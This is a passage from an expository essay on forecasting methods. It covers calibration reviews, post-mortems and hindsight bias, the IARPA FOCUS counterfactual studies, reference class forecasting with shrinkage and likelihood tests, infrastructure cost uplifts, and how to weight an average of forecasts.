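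This calculation assumes that the forty questions are independent. If they came in ten groups of four that always resolved the same way, as Senate races might when one polling error affects them all, the forecaster would have only ten independent results. The standard error would double to 11 points, and the gap would be less than two standard errors, which is only suggestive evidence.

If the questions were independent, the forecaster should stop saying 85%, but switching to 65% would be reading too much into forty cases, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. Moving halfway, to 75%, is safer. If the true rate is 65%, this cuts the calibration error from 0.04 to 0.01, and if it is 80%, then 75% is no worse than 85% was.

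Finding the cause of the overconfidence requires reading the notes on the 14 misses. Even a calibrated forecaster would have had about six misses, so a reviewer who finds a fault behind all 14 has probably mistaken chance for error in about six of them.

The reviewer also has to read the notes on the successes. Suppose the forecaster skipped the base rate in 9 of the 14 misses, which looks damning. Here are two records in which that is true:

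| | Forecasts without a base rate | Forecasts with a base rate |
|---|---|---|
| First record | 5 of 14 came true (36%) | 21 of 26 came true (81%) |
| Second record | 17 of 26 came true (65%) | 9 of 14 came true (64%) |

In the first record, the forecasts that skipped the base rate did much worse, and those that used one came true close to 85% of the time, as they should have. In the second, skipping the base rate was unrelated to the results, because the forecaster skipped it just as often when the forecast came true. Someone who reviewed only the misses could not tell these records apart. Even the first record doesn't prove that skipping the base rate caused the worse results, since the forecaster may have skipped it on questions with no good past cases, which might have been harder anyway.

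It therefore makes sense to change the method only when the same fault recurs on unrelated questions and appears more often among misses than hits. Misreading the question is an exception, because rereading the wording takes a minute and is unlikely to do harm. One such mistake is reason enough to start rereading every question.

### An awkward result from the tournament

The ten-part training described earlier, CHAMPS KNOW, taught Good Judgment Project volunteers to hold post-mortems (the P). But when Chang and colleagues examined which parts of the training were associated with better forecasts, post-mortems ranked last by a wide margin.

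In the fourth year of the tournament, the project added ten boxes, one for each piece of advice, to the form on which trained individuals explained their forecasts. The forecasters ticked the boxes for the advice they had used, and they ticked at least one on 69% of the 6,714 explanations they submitted. Chang and colleagues then scored the probability given with each explanation and standardized the scores by comparing each one with the average for the same question. Lower scores are better.

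| Box ticked | Explanations | Average standardized score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right effort for each question | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust forecasts | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
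| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
| Post-mortem | 88 | 1.04 |
| No box ticked | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters (no boxes) | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Three of the associations were statistically significant. Comparison classes went with better scores, while other perspectives and post-mortems went with worse ones.

Post-mortems may do harm, for instance by leading people to overcorrect for their last mistake, but it is hard to believe that a short written review could do as much harm as would be needed here. Trained forecasters' explanations averaged about 0.40 overall, against 0.49 for untrained forecasters, so post-mortems would have to do about seven times as much harm as the whole training course did good.

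Chang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation. People usually hold post-mortems after inaccurate forecasts, so someone who has just missed badly goes back to explain what went wrong and ticks the post-mortem box for that forecast. In that case, the bad score caused the post-mortem. This would also explain why the average score is so high, because people rarely write post-mortems about forecasts that were only slightly off.

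The tag might also mark unusual questions, such as those with a last-minute surprise. Standardizing removes part of this problem, since a question that everyone got wrong would not make any one forecaster look especially bad. But a surprise could still spread the scores out. The most confident forecasters would do worst and be the most likely to write about it, which is nearly the same explanation as the previous one.

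The table also rests on less evidence than it suggests. Chang and colleagues treated every explanation as independent, but one person could submit many, so the 88 post-mortems may have come from a few people with poor records.

The result for "other perspectives" is a good reason not to read any of these associations as cause and effect. Considering other people's views was associated with worse forecasts, yet when the project randomly assigned some volunteers to teams, where they met plenty of other views, the teams were more accurate. A similar experiment for post-mortems would randomly assign some forecasters to review their resolved questions, then compare their scores on new questions with those of forecasters who did not. The tournament did not include one, so it provides no usable estimate of whether post-mortems help.

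Later research gives some support to the good result for comparison classes. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, call the tag evidence "far from decisive" because people are poor at reporting afterwards how they reached a judgment. They looked instead for comparison classes in forecasters' written rationales. On a question about whether North Korea would launch a missile, one forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention, while another noted that the last launch of that type had been in 2017, which is the start of a base rate. The researchers trained a program to recognise such reasoning from words like "average", "last" and "year", and found more of it in top forecasters' rationales.

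They also used only each forecaster's first explanation on a question, which the forecaster wrote before knowing the outcome. A bad result therefore could not have prompted the explanation, though it may have prompted the post-mortems. The finding is still a correlation, and top forecasters differ from others in many ways.

### What distorts a review

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that one had expected it. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested for it when President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972. Before the trips, they asked students to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes, and they later asked them to recall their estimates. *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that when students believed an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had.

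Hindsight bias can distort a forecaster's methods as well as their memories. If the outcome now seems to have been obvious, the evidence that pointed to it seems to have deserved more weight. The forecaster is then tempted to give that kind of evidence more weight next time, having forgotten how much evidence pointed the other way. AI Impacts lists Tetlock's advice to look for the errors behind mistakes while watching for hindsight bias, but a warning alone is unlikely to be enough. According to Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research, telling people about biases is the cheapest way to reduce them and also the least effective. Written notes are better protection because they don't depend on the forecaster's self-control.

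Notes do less to prevent outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the person could have known. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave people descriptions of medical decisions, such as whether to perform a risky operation. People rated the same decision more favourably when the patient lived than when the patient died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. Similarly, a forecaster can remember saying 85% and exactly why, and still decide that the reasoning was bad because the event didn't happen.

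The trained teams that lost points when a fisherman killed a coast guard officer had made a sensible low forecast, but reviewing it might have taught them to expect more such deaths. One precaution is to ask a colleague who doesn't know the outcome to read the notes and judge the probability. Such a colleague is hard to find for a presidential election, but easy to find for a question about Spanish bond yields three years ago.

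Both biases can lead forecasters to blame their methods too readily, but experts with a reputation to protect are more likely to blame theirs too little. Tetlock began studying experts in 1984, when American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan would push the Soviet Union into a harder line and conservatives thought that the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Gorbachev's reforms or the Soviet collapse, but as Tetlock recalls in the *Fireside Chat*, almost everyone felt vindicated. Conservatives said that Reagan had won the Cold War, while liberals said that the Soviet economy had been crumbling anyway.

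Tetlock and colleagues describe two defences that experts use when they have been wrong. The close-call defence is that the predicted event almost happened, and the timing defence is that it will still happen, but later. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock found that experts whose predictions had failed favoured such defences more than those whose predictions had come true. This difference is suspicious because, if a close call excuses a forecaster who was narrowly wrong, it should count equally against one who was narrowly right.

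The defences are sometimes true, though. Cindy Hyde-Smith lost so narrowly in Mississippi that a forecaster who had given her an 85% chance of winning was almost right about the vote. A reviewer can accept the close-call defence when the forecaster also predicted a number, such as the margin, and can check how far off it was. The timing defence can be tested if the forecaster states a new deadline and a new probability. Someone who says "85% by December" and then "85% by next December" has made two forecasts, both of which can turn out to be wrong.

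Tetlock and colleagues argue that tournaments make these excuses harder to keep up. A side can easily explain away one loss, but it faces more pressure to reconsider as it keeps losing.

### Lessons as claims about what would have happened

Even an honest reviewer with good notes can draw a lesson that fits one forecast but fails on others. "We should have trusted the polls" means that the forecasters would have been right if they had trusted the polls. It also implies that, on other questions, trusting polls more will help more often than it hurts. After the 2026 midterms, the first claim was plausible for Mississippi, but the second would have failed in Georgia, where the polls were much further off.

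People make counterfactual claims freely, often without noticing. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* cites research in which people judged what caused the result of the 2020 US presidential election, an event with many interacting causes. Tetlock points out that "Reagan won the Cold War" sounds like a fact but depends on how the Soviet Union would have fared under two terms of Jimmy Carter and two of Walter Mondale, which nobody knows.

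Gill and colleagues suggest a partial way around this. A good explanation of the past should also predict evidence that nobody has examined yet. In their example, at least one historian concluded that the dispute over Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ended in 1940 because of the friendship between Churchill and Roosevelt, but documents found later showed that the debts caused friction for decades. A forecaster can test an explanation in the same way. If the Mississippi forecasts failed because they ignored unusual turnout among young voters, then counties with many young voters should show the largest errors, and the forecaster can write down that prediction before opening the county results. This tests the explanation of one miss, but not whether a new rule would improve other forecasts.

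### FOCUS and histories that can be rerun

IARPA, which sponsored the forecasting tournament, later funded a program called FOCUS to measure directly how good people are at making counterfactual claims. IARPA's *Proposers Day Notification for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* (2017) explains that organisations review a failure, decide what would have prevented it and turn the answer into standard practice, but that there was little evidence that such lessons are usually correct.

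In a later summary, IARPA claims that research in several disciplines has found experience-based best practices to be "generally ineffective", but it doesn't name the research. This is a stronger claim than the earlier one, which was that hardly anyone had checked whether the practices worked. The earlier claim is the safer premise, and it is enough to justify the program.

Since nobody can rerun real history, FOCUS used simulations. Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One of the simulations was Civilization V, a computer game in which rival empires explore, build cities and fight wars. The computer played against itself, and the forecasters received a report on one complete game. In one game, the Inca became the strongest power by turn 500. The forecasters had to say whether the Inca would still have done so if the river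 around their capital had been dry from the start. The researchers could dry up the river, run the game many times and measure the average effect.

The Good Judgment team's 30 superforecasters answered 100 such questions over a year. One of them, the economist Ezra Karger, began with 50 practice games of six players each, which gave him 300 cases for calculating how often a civilization reached a given size. Another, the retired pharmacist Elaine Rich, condensed a 57-page report to about 200 words. They considered the effect of the river only after this. They also considered that a weaker start might help the Inca by making them a less tempting target.

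Four teams competed. The control group consisted of students of intelligence analysis at Mercyhurst University, who had no extra training in counterfactuals.

| Team | Participants | First-round accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.6 standard deviations above the control group |
| Raytheon BBN | Members of the public who had passed a screening test | 0.37 above |
| Charles River Analytics | Participants using its own reasoning process | About level |

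The results show that some groups are better than others at judging what would have happened, but they give much less evidence about why. The superforecasters had already proved themselves in earlier tournaments. Raytheon BBN, a research firm, wanted a process that anyone could use, and had its volunteers follow eight steps that alternated between working alone and discussing their answers. But it also selected those volunteers with intelligence and personality tests, so their advantage over the students could have come from the process, the selection or both.

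The third team's result is more discouraging. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* describes a process designed to stop analysts from following a single chain of events suggested by what had actually happened. Hindsight encourages this error, but in the first round the team did no better than students who didn't use the process.

Few results from later work have been published. In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues report on teams of three who used a process called IMPACT. Each member studied the background, listed causes and made a forecast, then revised it after a discussion. The researchers compared ways of combining the members' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts alongside the final ones improved the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple combination. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the factual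 outcomes made it worse by 0.0019. Differences this small may be noise, but they provide no evidence that the people who best understand what happened are also the best at judging what would have happened otherwise. The comparison also doesn't test IMPACT itself, because every team used it.

FOCUS measured whether people could answer "what if" questions about a game, but not whether the lessons they learned improved their later forecasts. Tetlock calls it a leap of faith to expect skill in simulated worlds to carry over to the real one. Don Moore, a psychologist who worked on the Good Judgment Project but not on FOCUS, told Quartz that he was sceptical, partly because his research had found that people who overcome overconfidence in one area may remain overconfident in another.

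Karger has since helped to build a similar test, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026). It uses saved games of Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. The researchers change a civilization's government or add 500 gold to its treasury, then continue the game to score predictions about the altered world. They have tested mainly AI models. In a pilot, ten people answered only ordinary forecasting questions, and the average of their forecasts scored about the same as giving every possible answer equal probability.

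### Debriefs and pre-mortems

The evidence that reviews help looks much stronger outside forecasting. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Structured debriefs, in which people discuss how a task went and what to do differently, improved performance by about 25% on average compared with control groups.

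Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict IARPA's claim that experience-based practices rarely work. A flight crew that skips a step in a simulator can usually see the result and repeat the exercise the next day. A forecaster who gave the wrong probability of a coup sees only whether the coup happened, perhaps a year later, and may never get a similar question. Debriefs should work best for the parts of forecasting that resemble simulator exercises, such as sharing information with teammates and remembering to update forecasts. There is less reason to expect debriefs to improve the accuracy of the probabilities by 25%.

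A pre-mortem avoids hindsight because it happens before the outcome. The forecaster imagines that the forecast has failed and writes down why. The usual evidence for the technique is an experiment in which people explained an event more fully when told to treat it as certain than when told that it might happen (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, *Back to the Future*, 1989). The experiment did not test whether their reasons were correct or led to better probabilities. In a later experiment, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic at a university. Those who held a pre-mortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses.

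Lowering confidence improves accuracy only for forecasters who were overconfident. Suppose a pre-mortem lowers a forecast from 85% to 75%. This improves the expected Brier score by 0.03 for a forecaster whose 85% forecasts came true 65% of the time, but worsens it by 0.01 for one who is well calibrated.

Pre-mortems could do more harm on unlikely events. If a forecaster gives a coup a 5% chance, imagining that the forecast has failed means imagining the coup, and a vivid story about how it happened may make the coup seem more likely than it is. Ordinary forecasters in the tournament already expected change too often.

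The closest evidence on accuracy comes from two related techniques. One is dialectical bootstrapping, which Gill and colleagues recommend to historians. People make an estimate, consider why it might be wrong and then make another. When Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried this in 2009 with the dates of historical events, the average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first. The other technique is the scenario training from the first year of the tournament. The training improved accuracy, but imagining the best and worst cases was only one part of it and may not have been what helped.

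A forecaster can easily test pre-mortems on their own questions by writing down a probability before and after each exercise, then scoring both when the question resolves.

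## Choosing and switching reference classes

When forecasters find that a wrong base rate caused an error, they have to look for a better set of past cases. They usually have several to choose from, and the base rates can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster is estimating the probability that a minority coalition government will fall within a year, and that 10% of all parliamentary governments fall in a given year, compared with 25% of earlier governments in the same country and 40% of minority coalitions elsewhere. The government belongs to all three classes, and counting the cases more carefully will not show which figure to use.

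Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is an obvious difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that other interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who calls a 10% estimate a personal judgment still has to explain why they chose 10% rather than, for example, 40%.

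No rule picks the right class every time. Taken to its limit, "use the most similar cases" leaves only the present government, whose fate nobody knows yet. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, separate the problem of finding one case's probability from that of making many predictions at once. They argue that statistical tools cannot solve the first but can efficiently reduce the second. This helps forecasters who want to improve their methods, because they need a way of choosing classes that works over hundreds of questions, even if nobody can prove it right for any one of them.

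### Broad and narrow classes

Most cases in a broad class are not much like the one in question, but narrowing the class to better matches leaves fewer cases. Suppose the 10% comes from 1,000 governments and the 40% from only ten, four of which fell. Chance typically shifts a rate based on ten such cases by about 15 points, compared with 1 point for the thousand. But many of the thousand governments had secure majorities, so their rate, though precise, may not apply to a government without one.

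Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam found this trade-off in data on 52 projects. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), reports that matching projects on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer projects were left in each class.

Forecasters can compromise by using shrinkage, which pulls the narrow rate towards the broad one:

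$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{events} + m \times \text{broad rate}}{\text{cases} + m}$$

With 4 events in 10 narrow cases, a broad rate of 10% and $m = 20$, this gives

$$\frac{4 + 20 \times 0.10}{10 + 20} = \frac{6}{30} = 20\%$$

The number $m$ is how many narrow cases the forecaster thinks the broad rate is worth. Setting it to 20 is like having seen 20 more minority coalitions, two of which fell. Because there are only ten real ones, the broad rate gets two-thirds of the weight. With 40 falls in 100 real cases, the same $m$ would give an estimate of 35%.

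Choosing $m$ means deciding how much narrow classes differ from the broad class that contains them. If their true rates follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, then their typical distance from the broad rate $r$ is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/(m+1)}$. For the coalition example:

| $m$ | Typical distance of narrow classes' true rates from 10% | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
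| 4 | 13 points | 31% |
| 20 | 7 points | 20% |
| 100 | 3 points | 13% |

A forecaster can roughly estimate $m$ by seeing how widely the rates vary across other narrow classes, such as majority coalitions or caretaker governments, but this takes a lot of data. With ten cases in each class, chance alone would spread the observed rates by about 9 points, and the true differences implied by $m = 20$ would raise this only to about 11. Someone with five or six such classes could not tell a spread of 9 points from one of 11. It would be better to try several values of $m$ and see how much the forecast changes. Here it changes a lot, so the forecaster should not put much trust in the 20%.

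Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer proposed keeping the reference class but giving the most similar cases more weight. Bordley started with a forecast from a reference class and adjusted it using a forecast from a model of the case. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either one alone, although Cantarelli and colleagues note that he tested it on simulated decisions, not real projects.

### When to switch

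When two classes overlap without one containing the other, the forecaster has to decide which describes the new cases better. Suppose a forecaster follows civil-war ceasefires that have international monitors. Of all monitored ceasefires (class A), 10% collapse within a month, compared with 40% of all civil-war ceasefires (class B). The forecaster favours A by 4 to 1. Eight more of these ceasefires then begin, and three collapse.

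The forecaster can compare how probable this result is under each class:

$$\frac{0.4^3 \times 0.6^5}{0.1^3 \times 0.9^5} \approx 8.4$$

The result is 8.4 times as likely if the new ceasefires behave like class B as if they behave like class A. The forecaster started with odds of 4 to 1 for A, so the odds are now about 2 to 1 for B. The forecaster can keep both classes and average their rates, weighted by these odds. This average was 16% before the eight ceasefires and is now 30%.

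With only eight ceasefires, a single collapse makes a large difference to the result. If two had collapsed instead of three, the ratio would have been 1.4 and the forecaster would still favour A by nearly 3 to 1. The test is also better at rejecting A than at confirming B. A third class with a rate of 25% would have fit the data better than A by 6.3 to 1, and the eight ceasefires hardly distinguish it from B. The calculation assumes that the ceasefires are independent, but if all three collapses came from one army's offensive, they are closer to a single event.

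The forecaster must have named class B and its 40% rate before seeing the eight outcomes. Someone who picks a class afterwards can look for one with a rate close to three in eight, and history contains enough cases that they will find one. A class chosen that way always fits the data at least as well as A does, even when A is correct, so its good fit is not evidence for it.

Searching through many groups of cases causes the same trouble. If the true collapse rate is 10%, a group of eight ceasefires has only about a 4% chance of three or more collapses. But a forecaster who divides past ceasefires by region, length of war, signatories and other features may get twenty groups of eight. If the groups don't overlap and all have a true rate of 10%, the chance that at least one has three or more collapses is 54%. The forecaster could easily find a reason why that group is special. A pattern found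 this way can suggest a new class, but the forecaster then has to start a new count using only ceasefires that have not yet happened.

### What accurate forecasters write

Forecasters' explanations give some evidence of whether those who explicitly choose a comparison class are more accurate. Karvetski and colleagues trained a program to spot comparison classes, using pairs of explanations for 100 questions from a 2019 IARPA tournament. In each pair, one explanation used a comparison class and the other didn't. The program's scores correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, so the program is usable but rough.

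They also used software to measure dialectical complexity, the degree to which a writer weighs competing views against each other instead of adding more reasons for one side. The table shows the correlation between each measure and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| People | 485 paid online workers | 1,948 yearly records of volunteers, including superforecasters |
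| Explanations | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tentative words, such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The comparison-class correlations are modest, accounting for about 3% and 10% of the differences in accuracy between people. However, they appeared in two quite different groups, while the result for tentative words did not appear in both.

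Effort may explain part of the link between comparison classes and accuracy, because people who write more have more room to mention past cases. In the 2019 tournament, the comparison-class score correlated at more than 0.70 with the length of the explanation, and length alone correlated at 0.12 with accuracy. Controlling for length would still leave a correlation of roughly 0.14 between comparison classes and accuracy.

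In the Good Judgment Project's fourth year, the text measure correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.33) than the boxes forecasters ticked did (0.15). The two measures were only loosely related, which supports the researchers' doubts about self-reports.

Trained people mentioned more comparison classes in their explanations than untrained people did, and teams mentioned more than individuals. The difference between superforecasters and other trained teams was much smaller. Most people may therefore be able to pick up the habit of using base rates from a short course, and the best forecasters' remaining advantage may come from something else. The project assigned the training at random, but Karvetski and colleagues included only people who had explained at least ten forecasts, so the groups they compared were no longer fully random.

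### Forecasting the cost of projects

Construction planners have used reference classes on a larger scale than anyone in the tournaments. The idea goes back to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman liked to explain it with a story about his own failure, which Flyvbjerg (2006) retells in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*.

Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members each wrote down how long they thought the work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed. He remembered that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

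Kahneman concedes in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's survey was informal. The story is useful because the expert had known about the other teams but ignored them in his own first estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that this is typical. People tend to take the inside view, treating each problem as unique and basing their forecast on the plan while neglecting the statistics of past cases.

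Flyvbjerg, a specialist in the planning of large projects, turned the idea into a procedure. A planner collects completed projects of the same type, works out how far each went over its estimate, and finds where the new project should fall in that range. He reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. For the UK Department for Transport, he and the consultancy Cowi converted such records into uplifts, percentages that planners add to their cost estimates. In the class of 172 road projects, 80% overran by at most 32%, so a road planner willing to accept a 20% risk of overspending adds 32%.

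| Class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overspending | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% |

This table still has the reference class problem. The department groups guided buses on wheels with roads and guided buses on tracks with rail. At a 50% risk, a £100 million guided bus scheme would therefore need a budget of £115 million if it ran on wheels or £140 million if it ran on tracks.

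In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail uplifts to a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of £255 million. The promoters had budgeted about £320 million, but with the uplifts the line needed £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. The road uplift would have given £337 million, not far above the promoters' figure. Rail is surely the better class for a tram, but promoters who wanted a lower number could have argued for the road class because trams run along streets.

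In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined cost overruns after the UK made the method compulsory in 2003. An earlier government review had found an average overrun of 38% in 50 large public projects. In 39 transport projects approved after the change, the average was 5%. The method may not explain the whole drop, because the two groups contained different kinds of projects and the later one excluded cancelled and unfinished projects.

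Park also compared the UK projects with 68 in the United States, where planners used Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many possible costs from assumptions about a project's risks. The UK set budgets that should have been enough for half its projects, and 62% stayed within them. US budgets should have been enough for 70% of projects, but only 53% stayed within them. With samples of this size, chance could easily explain why the UK exceeded its target, but not why the US missed its own. The countries differ in other ways, but adding the US comparison still gives better evidence than the before-and-after comparison alone, because it makes general progress in construction a less likely explanation.

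The UK projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. The uplifts corrected the average error, but forecasters could not use them to tell which projects would go wrong, because every project in a class gets the same percentage. In terms of Murphy's split, the uplifts improved calibration but did little for discrimination within a class.

Most of the comparisons that Cantarelli and colleagues review favour reference class forecasting, with some exceptions. In a database of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best cost forecasts before the design stage, but regression models did better once detailed designs existed. In Iceland, a study of 110 transport projects found no urgent reason to adopt it, because the existing forecasts were already good. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have stopped some bad dams but also many that were worth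 building. Details of the case deserve more weight as they become more informative, and correcting for optimism helps little when forecasters weren't optimistic.

Flyvbjerg blames overruns on planners' optimism and on deliberate understatement by promoters who want funding. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, dispute the methods and conclusions of the 2002 research in which Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued for this view. Love and other critics think complexity and uncertainty explain overruns better than bias does, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. Pinto objects that the uplifts correct for past overruns without accounting for their causes.

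A forecaster can use the uplifts without settling this argument, since past overruns are a guide to future ones as long as the causes persist, whatever they are. But a forecaster who doesn't know the causes won't notice when they go away.

### The dispute over the outside view

Supporters of the outside view believe it protects forecasters against persuasive stories. A detailed plan can feel convincing because each step seems likely, even though a delay at any step would spoil the schedule. Flyvbjerg adds that people who start from a reference class don't have to imagine events or judge their own abilities, so they can't get those things wrong.

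Forecasters can still choose the wrong class, however. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which recommends the method, calls choosing a class "both art and science" and accepts that the outside view may miss outcomes with no precedent. Karvetski and colleagues also grant that insight into an unusual leader will sometimes predict better than a crude class of dissimilar cases, but over a long series of questions they would still bet on the forecaster who uses the base rate.

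In a summary of the Good Judgment Project evidence written for AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo recommended using the outside view far more than comes naturally. About two years later, he had changed his mind about how useful the idea was in practice. He argued that the term was doing more harm than good among the people he debated with, because people had come to use it for many unrelated practices. He suggested dropping it and naming the particular technique instead.

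His complaint about the label doesn't weaken the evidence for base rates. People might say they are taking the outside view when they extend a trend line, defer to experts or distrust a conclusion because it sounds strange. Each may be sensible, but the overrun data and the rationale studies are not tests of any of them. A reviewer therefore learns very little from "I used the outside view", but can check "I used 14 ceasefires since 1990, four of which collapsed".

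Opponents can also each pick a reference class that suits them, which is sometimes called reference class tennis. Before the 2026 midterms, a hopeful Democrat could have cited polling errors from past midterms, and a hopeful Republican could have cited errors from presidential years, which implied fewer Democratic seats. Both would have been taking the outside view, but wishful thinking would still have influenced their forecasts through their choice of class.

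This is a serious objection to treating any single base rate as neutral, but forecasters can reduce the problem. They can list the plausible classes before looking up the rates, then give a forecast for each. If the rates are close, the choice hardly matters. If they are far apart, forecasters who disagree about the class can write down what each one implies for the next several cases and apply the likelihood test when the results come in. This may take years for elections but could be fairly quick for ceasefires or building projects.

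### Signs that a class has expired

A reference class that once worked well can stop fitting new cases, and one sign of this is a run of misses in the same direction. If a class still fits, estimates taken from the middle of its range should be too high about as often as too low, so six misses in a row on the same side would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. But a forecaster who watches twenty classes has a nearly even chance of seeing at least one such run by luck. Runs can also end abruptly. Polls had gone a long time without underestimating Democrats, but they did so in 2026. A run is therefore a good reason to look for a cause, but it is weak evidence that the next miss will be on the same side.

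Forecasters can sometimes see that the process behind their reference class has changed before their forecasts start to miss. A central bank might get a new mandate, or a country might replace its voting system, and the old cases would then have come from a process that no longer exists. Using a base rate can also change the process. Park mentions the worry that planners may submit even more optimistic estimates if they know that officials will add an uplift. Uplifts calculated from the old estimates would then be too small.

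The definition of a figure can also change while its name stays the same. Since 2003, British transport budgets have normally included an uplift to correct for optimism. Someone who added the old 38% average overrun to a new £100 million budget would forecast £138 million, correcting for the same optimism twice. The later projects in Park's data ran over by only 5% on average. The stage at which planners make an estimate matters too. Ove Arup warned that even its £400 million estimate for the Edinburgh tram was probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for estimates made at the decision to build, and the tram plans had not reached that stage.

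Reference classes therefore need updating. The Department for Transport's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) revised classes that dated from 2004. Forecasters who suspect that a class is out of date can still use its old rate as the broad rate in the shrinkage formula and lower $m$, so that new cases count for more. With an old rate of 10% and three events in eight new cases, $m = 20$ gives an estimate of 18%, while $m = 5$ gives 27%.

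## Averaging several methods

A forecaster often has several reasonable answers to the same question, such as a base rate, a statistical model's output and a colleague's judgment. With only a few dozen resolved questions, the forecaster usually can't tell which source is best, but can average the answers instead of choosing one.

In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) show why averaging helps, using two estimates of a quantity whose true value is 100. If the estimates are 110 and 120, their average is 115, which misses by 15. Picking one of the two at random would miss by the same amount on average. If the second estimate is 80 instead of 120, it is still off by 20, but the average is 95, which misses by 5. Averaging beats a random pick when the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing, and otherwise does equally well.

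Bracketing is more common when methods make different mistakes. Suppose that $k$ methods are unbiased and have the same error variance, $\sigma^2$ (their average squared error). The errors of any two have correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The error variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(k-1)\rho)}{k}$$

With five methods, the variance of the average's error is 0.2σ² when $\rho$ is 0 but 0.84σ² when $\rho$ is 0.8. In the second case, adding a sixth similar method lowers the variance only to 0.83σ², and adding more can't bring it below 0.8σ². Adding a method whose errors are unrelated to the others' instead lowers it to 0.61σ². Even if that method's typical error were three times as large as the others', adding it would help as much as adding a sixth similar one.

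The forecaster can do better still by first averaging the five similar methods and then averaging the result with the dissimilar one, which gives 0.46σ². Five election models built on the same polls should therefore count as closer to one method than to five.

### Choosing the weights

In 1969 the economists J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out how much weight each method should get. For two unbiased methods, A and B, the best weight on A is

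$$w_A=\frac{\sigma_B^2-\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

and B gets the rest. Suppose both forecast the winning margin in elections. A typically misses by 4 points and B by 5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Then

$$w_A=\frac{25-10}{16+25-20}=\frac{15}{21}\approx 71\%$$

If the correlation were 0.8, A would get all the weight, because B would add nothing that A lacked.

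In practice, the forecaster has to estimate these quantities from past results, and the weights estimated to be best often do worse than equal weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarises Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation that estimating the weights adds error. When the best weights are nearly equal, this error can exceed the benefit of using estimated weights instead of equal ones.

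The election example shows how large the effect can be. The table is based on the assumptions that the errors follow a bell curve and that neither method changes over time.

| Forecast | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| A alone | 4.00 |
| Equal weights | 3.91 |
| Weights estimated from 10 past elections | 4.01 |
| Halfway between equal weights and those estimates | 3.87 |
| Weights estimated from 100 past elections | 3.80 |
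| Best possible weights | 3.78 |

Weights estimated from ten elections do slightly worse than ignoring B. Matching the accuracy of equal weights takes about 17 elections, or more than 60 years of US presidential races. With more methods, the forecaster has more weights to estimate and needs a longer record.

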